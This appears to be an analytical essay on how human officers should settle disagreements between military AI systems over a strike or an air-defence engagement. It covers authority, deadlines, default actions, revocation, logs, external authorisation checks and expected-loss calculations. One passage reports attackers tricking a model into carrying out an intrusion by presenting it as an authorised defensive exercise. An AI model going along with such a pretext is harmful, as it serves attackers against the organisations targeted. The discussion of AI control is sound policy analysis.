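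If the objector gives no reason, the person deciding has nothing to check. "Do not concur" alone from the brigade's AI might mean that the vehicle is a truck or that the guns are out of range, and an officer could run out of time finding out which. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling software agents, requires the system to make the full context of a suspended action available to whoever must approve it. For a dispute about facts, the most useful context is the system's probability estimate, the sensors it is based on and the time of the latest data.

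In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes that a military AI state its disagreement and then defer to an explicit human override, except at fixed safety limits.

### Who decides

The person who decides should have authority over every weapon that could hit the target. In the strike example, the brigade commander can stop the brigade's guns from firing but cannot stop the division from sending an aircraft, so the division commander should decide. The division should also name a duty officer to decide when the commander is asleep or out of contact.

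The division could instead let the brigade commander decide about everything in the brigade's area, because the brigade is closer. That would also work if the division stopped sending its own aircraft there without asking. If no single person is named to decide, both headquarters may act on their own views, much as the two crews at Überlingen followed different authorities, or each may wait for the other.

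Disagreements are harder to settle in an allied brigade. As The Cove points out, an Australian commander fighting beside allies still answers to Australian law and the Australian people, and partners keep their own targeting standards. An American duty officer therefore could not overrule an Australian red card on the use of Australian guns. The two countries would need to agree beforehand on whether an Australian hold also keeps American aircraft away. Oktenli, in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, recommends that allies agree in advance how to communicate, review and, where necessary, walk back autonomous engagements.

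### How long they have

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control partly on the time between when people can observe an action and when it becomes irreversible. The score runs from 0, when the two coincide, to 1, when they are hours apart. The same interval is a sensible basis for a deadline, but the staff must also allow time to carry out the decision.

Suppose the vehicle will leave the crossroads at 10:46. The guns need 90 seconds to aim and fire, the shells fly for 30 seconds, and a message can take another 30 seconds to get through. The officer must therefore decide by 10:43:30. If the brigade objects at 10:41, that leaves two and a half minutes to settle the disagreement.

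Without a deadline, the argument can continue until the vehicle leaves, and the dispute then ends without anyone having decided it. A late approval can be worse than none. If the officer approved the strike at 10:44:30, the shells would land at 10:47, after the vehicle had left and perhaps after somebody else had arrived. The authority to approve the strike should therefore expire at the deadline.

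The deadline also limits how many disputes one officer can handle. If each takes a minute and three arrive together, the officer finishes the last one after three minutes, which is too late. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* handles a similar problem by limiting how many suspended actions may wait at once, and the system immediately denies new ones beyond that limit. A headquarters could use such a limit to warn units that nobody will answer in time, though automatic denial would be dangerous in air defence.

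### What the weapons do meanwhile

The guns, the drone and the aircraft need compatible defaults in case the officer does not answer. Otherwise the guns might hold while the drone fires, only because two manufacturers chose different settings.

"Hold" is also an incomplete instruction because it doesn't specify what the machine should do instead. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review on controlling robots and other autonomous machines, treats choosing a replacement action as a separate problem from blocking the original one. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a drone in flight has to circle, return or land. The officer would probably want this drone to keep filming the vehicle.

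The AARM specification requires a system to deny a deferred action by default when time runs out. This is sensible for most office software, where a delayed action can often go ahead later. It works poorly for a battery defending a base, because a missile could hit before anyone can make a second request.

The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* associates permission to find and destroy targets with intense fighting where no civilians are present, and says the authority a commander gives will depend heavily on the risks. A commander could use the same reasoning to set different defaults for different locations, such as a desert and a town.

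Somebody has to make these choices before the fighting starts. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board at the command decides whether an AI agent may perform a task without human intervention. Such a board could set defaults for each kind of task in advance, though it would be far too slow to settle a dispute about a moving vehicle.

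### Withdrawing the losing instruction

Once the officer has decided, every system that has the rejected instruction must stop acting on it. Otherwise the guns may stop firing while an aircraft continues towards the same target.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that could help because it works without finding and deleting every copy of an order. Each authorisation has an "authority epoch", which marks the version of authority it was issued under. Before a consequential action, the system checks that this version is still current. In the strike example, the original order might carry the number 14. When the officer decides to hold, the current number becomes 15, and a gun or aircraft that still has order 14 cannot fire.

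The method also allows a check for changes in the supporting conditions that don't affect the officer's authority. For example, a bus might stop beside the vehicle after the officer approves the strike. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling software agents, re-evaluates an action after a person approves it, so approval alone does not start the action. A weapon with this kind of control would check for the bus before firing, if one of its sensors could detect it.

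Orders to a drone that may lose its radio link still need an expiry time. The drawback is that the drone will abandon a real launcher when the order expires, and an enemy can cause this by jamming the link for long enough.

### What goes in the record

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* lists evidence snapshots, model and action versions, and reason codes among the possible contents of a log. The four grounds for an objection could serve as reason codes. The officer would press one button during the dispute and add an explanation later, so logging would take little time from the decision.

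The system's account of its own calculation cannot replace the officer's reason. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, point out that knowing which data an algorithm weighted most heavily does not explain the ethical judgement about whether to act. The archive they propose in their INSS commentary would include operators' inputs as well as the system's decisions.

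Without these records, the force will have little basis for the probability estimates that officers rely on in the next dispute.

### A check outside the AI

A default action is useful only if the weapon carries it out. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, proposed a way to enforce one. A mechanism outside the AI would determine whether each action was authorised, preferably using hardware that the AI does not control. The system could then act, hand the matter to a human, hold or abort. Before a high-stakes action, it would hold for a limited time and abort if authorisation had not arrived.

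Oktenli argues for putting the check outside the AI mainly because of a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers tricked a model into carrying out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise. An enemy who can deceive a model in this way may get past any restraint that exists only inside the model.

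This check would stop a weapon from acting without authority, but it would not settle a disagreement about the target. If the division commander has authorised the strike, the check would allow it regardless of what the brigade's drone has filmed. To use the check for disagreements, the force would have to treat an unanswered objection as a missing authorisation. It would then have to restrict who can object, because anyone who could file an objection could delay a strike.

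Oktenli also warns that steps that are harmless individually can together cause serious harm. He proposes giving a system less freedom as the target becomes more critical. That helps when one step is plainly dangerous, but it seems a weak defence when each step affects something unimportant.

In an August article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose its permission to fire as soon as its data become unreliable, and regain it only after sustained good evidence, independent confirmation or new input from an operator. Otherwise an enemy could influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. The same precaution would be useful when two systems disagree. If the brigade's AI classifies the vehicle as a truck for thirty seconds and as a launcher for one frame, that frame should not be enough to cancel its objection.

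One objection is that an enemy will jam continuously and create a sanctuary where the weapon never fires. Oktenli replies that letting the weapon fire on bad data does not defeat the jamming, and that a weapon without permission to engage can still track the target, move or relay information. This is a good answer for a munition flying near a town, but it is much less convincing for a base under missile attack, because tracking a missile without firing at it does not protect the base. Oktenli accepts that no single recovery rule suits every weapon, and cites defence against a saturation attack as a case that needs a separate rule.

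Experimental support is limited. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports 350 simulated runs of a related design that restricts a vehicle's freedom when its sensors become less trustworthy. The vehicle took unsafe actions 3.4 percent of the time with this design, compared with 42.3 percent with a simple on-off threshold. Oktenli proposed 75 runs with a physical rover to test whether the design could cope with real sensor noise. The simulation figures are his own, and he has provisional patents on the design. Slowing a rover when its sensors fail is also much easier than choosing between two working sensors that disagree.

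### Building the commander's intent in beforehand

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that final human approval comes too late. By then, algorithms may have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave the person little choice. Asking for approval at every earlier step would take too long, so they propose building the commander's intent into the software in advance, as constraints and weightings that guide each automated decision.

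Their model treats the system's behaviour as a mixture of slow changes in policy limits and the purpose of an operation, and fast changes in reactions to local events. A weighting function preserves the slow changes and strengthens or weakens the fast ones to suit the situation. A drone might therefore choose its own route around a storm while keeping to the commander's limit on civilian harm.

A commander could prevent some disagreements by deciding in advance how bad it would be to hit a truck compared with letting a launcher escape, and giving that judgement to both echelons' systems. Settling the same question in the two and a half minutes before the officer's deadline would be very difficult.

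However, turning intent into numbers is hard, and Annett and Giordano give no test results. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental Army planning tool that lets leaders direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says that clearly communicating intent to machines across a distributed team is still a major scientific hurdle. Even perfect communication would not settle a dispute between systems that have the same values but disagree about whether the vehicle is a truck.

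Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, also call for mandatory human checkpoints when an operation reaches a defined escalation threshold. This would save time by reserving human approval for the most serious decisions. They want more human involvement when the risk is high, and would allow more autonomy when time is short. The strike on the suspected launcher is both risky and urgent, so both parts of their advice apply, and they do not explain how to choose between them.

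In the INSS commentary, Annett and Giordano concede that human involvement may cause delay, but argue that it allows better judgements about civilian harm and the law. This is a reasonable defence of delay when firing can safely wait, but it needs more support when waiting might let a missile through.

### The suspected launcher, with numbers

The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose the vehicle was equally likely to be a launcher or a truck before either AI examined it. The division's AI now puts the probability of a launcher at 0.95, and the brigade's AI puts it at 0.20.

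These estimates are easier to combine as odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The division's odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the brigade's are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If the two systems used independent evidence, the officer can multiply the odds:

19 × 0.25 = 4.75

This gives a pooled probability of 4.75/(1 + 4.75), or about 0.826.

Suppose the commander has set the loss from striking a truck at 9 and the loss from missing a launcher at 1. If *p* is the probability that the target is a launcher, firing has an expected loss of 9(1 − *p*) and holding has an expected loss of *p*. Firing is better only when *p* is above 0.9. At 0.826, the expected loss is about 1.57 for firing and 0.83 for holding, so holding is better.

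This result is uncomfortable because holding fire would leave a real launcher untouched in more than four out of five such cases. It also depends heavily on the commander's values. If the commander rated the harm of striking a truck at 4, the threshold would be 0.8 and the guns would fire.

If the officer accepted the division's estimate of 0.95, the guns would fire. If the officer accepted the brigade's estimate because its drone was closer, the guns would not fire, but the officer would be ignoring strong evidence from the division. Pooling uses both estimates and shows how much more evidence the officer needs before firing. The odds have to rise from 4.75 to 9, so a further independent observation would have to be about 1.9 times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is a truck. A clear image from another angle might be enough.

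Under this procedure, the brigade objects on the facts at 10:41 and sends its footage and probability estimate to the division's duty officer. The officer orders a hold on the guns and any aircraft and asks for another drone pass. The hold cancels the earlier strike order. If new evidence raises the probability above 0.9 by 10:43:30, the officer can issue a new order to fire. Otherwise the hold remains, the drone keeps following the vehicle, and the log records the evidence and the officer's reason. If the officer never answers, the default is also to hold.

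### When the systems share a sensor

If both systems used the same intercepted radio signal, their evidence would not be independent, and multiplying their odds would count that signal twice.

Suppose the signal is *s* times as likely with a launcher as with a truck. Both systems' odds include *s*, so combining them counts it twice, and the officer must divide by it once. If the rest of their evidence is independent, the correct odds are 4.75/*s*.

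| What the shared signal indicates | *s* | Correct odds | Probability of a launcher | Decision at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher is four times as likely | 4 | 1.19 | 0.54 | Hold |
| Neither is more likely | 1 | 4.75 | 0.83 | Hold |
| A truck is twice as likely | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.90 | Fire, by a narrow margin |

In the last case, evidence of a truck surprisingly seems to lead to a strike. This happens because the original calculation counted that evidence twice, and removing the duplicate raises the probability of a launcher slightly above the threshold. An officer who does not know what the systems share cannot tell which case applies, and so can no longer rely on the pooled figure of 0.826. The officer could ask for evidence from a different sensor or let the default action take effect.

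The starting odds can cause a similar error. If both systems started from odds of 1 to 9 because launchers are rare in the area, multiplying their final odds would count that rarity twice. The corrected odds would be 4.75 × 9 = 42.75, or a probability of nearly 0.98.

The officer also needs to know whether the systems' probabilities are accurate. If the division's AI is right only 80 percent of the time when it reports 0.95 in cases like this, its odds should be 4 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The pooled odds would then be 1 to 1, so the vehicle would be equally likely to be a launcher or a truck.

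General test scores may not reveal such an error. War on the Rocks gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A force would need to test its classifier on trucks and launchers, preferably in conditions like those around the crossroads.

### An incoming missile

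Suppose the two systems give the same estimates, again from independent evidence, for an object flying towards a base. The object is either a missile or a harmless stray drone. Failing to stop a missile now carries a loss of 9, and shooting down a drone carries a loss of 1, so the threshold for firing is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The probability of a missile is 0.826, so the base should fire, with an expected loss of 0.174 because the object may be a drone.

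The crew might consider referring the decision to a higher headquarters. Suppose the reviewer there is always right but misses the deadline with probability *q*, and the default is to hold. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the expected cost is 0.826 × 9, or about 7.43. Referral therefore costs 7.43*q* on average, compared with 0.174 for engaging immediately. It pays only if

*q* < 0.174/7.43 ≈ 0.023.

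A reviewer who always judged correctly but missed more than about 2.3 percent of deadlines would leave the base worse off than if the crew had never asked. The off-switch game shows the value of deferring to a well-informed person, but that value disappears here if the person misses too many deadlines.

The result changes if the default is to engage, as in command by negation. A missed deadline then results in a loss of 0.174, so the loss from referral is 0.174*q*, which is never more than the loss from engaging immediately. This assumes the base can wait until the deadline without reducing its chance of hitting the missile.

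| | Suspected launcher | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful shot | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of missing a real target | 1 | 9 |
| Probability needed to fire | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best action without referral, and its cost | Hold, 0.826 | Engage, 0.174 |
| Cost of referral if the default is to hold | 0.826*q* | 7.43*q* |
| Cost of referral if the default is to engage | 1.57*q* | 0.174*q* |

No single default works well for both the launcher and the missile. Holding suits the launcher, because a missed deadline leaves the force no worse off than if it had held without asking. If the default were to engage, referring the decision to the officer would be worse than holding if the officer missed more than about 53 percent of deadlines. For the missile, holding by default is dangerous unless the reviewer almost always answers in time. Oktenli's proposal to abort without authorisation therefore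 makes sense for the strike on the launcher but could leave the base undefended.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer always answers in time but is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the object is. The expected loss with review is then 2.39*e* for the suspected launcher and 7.61*e* for the possible missile. Review improves on the best action without referral when *e* is below about 35 percent for the launcher, but only below about 2.3 percent for the missile. An officer with a blurred image and little time could still improve the decision about the launcher, but would probably make the base less safe by reviewing the decision about the missile.

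The missile calculation assumes that the object, if not a missile, is an empty drone. If it could be an airliner, a wrongful shot would do far more harm. If that harm is scored at 50 and the harm from a missed missile stays at 9, the threshold for firing rises to 50/59, or about 0.85. The pooled probability of 0.826 would then be too low to justify firing. A commander setting a default therefore has to consider what else might be in the area. A default to engage might be reasonable over empty sea, but it would be much harder to justify near Bandar Abbas, where Flight 655 took off.
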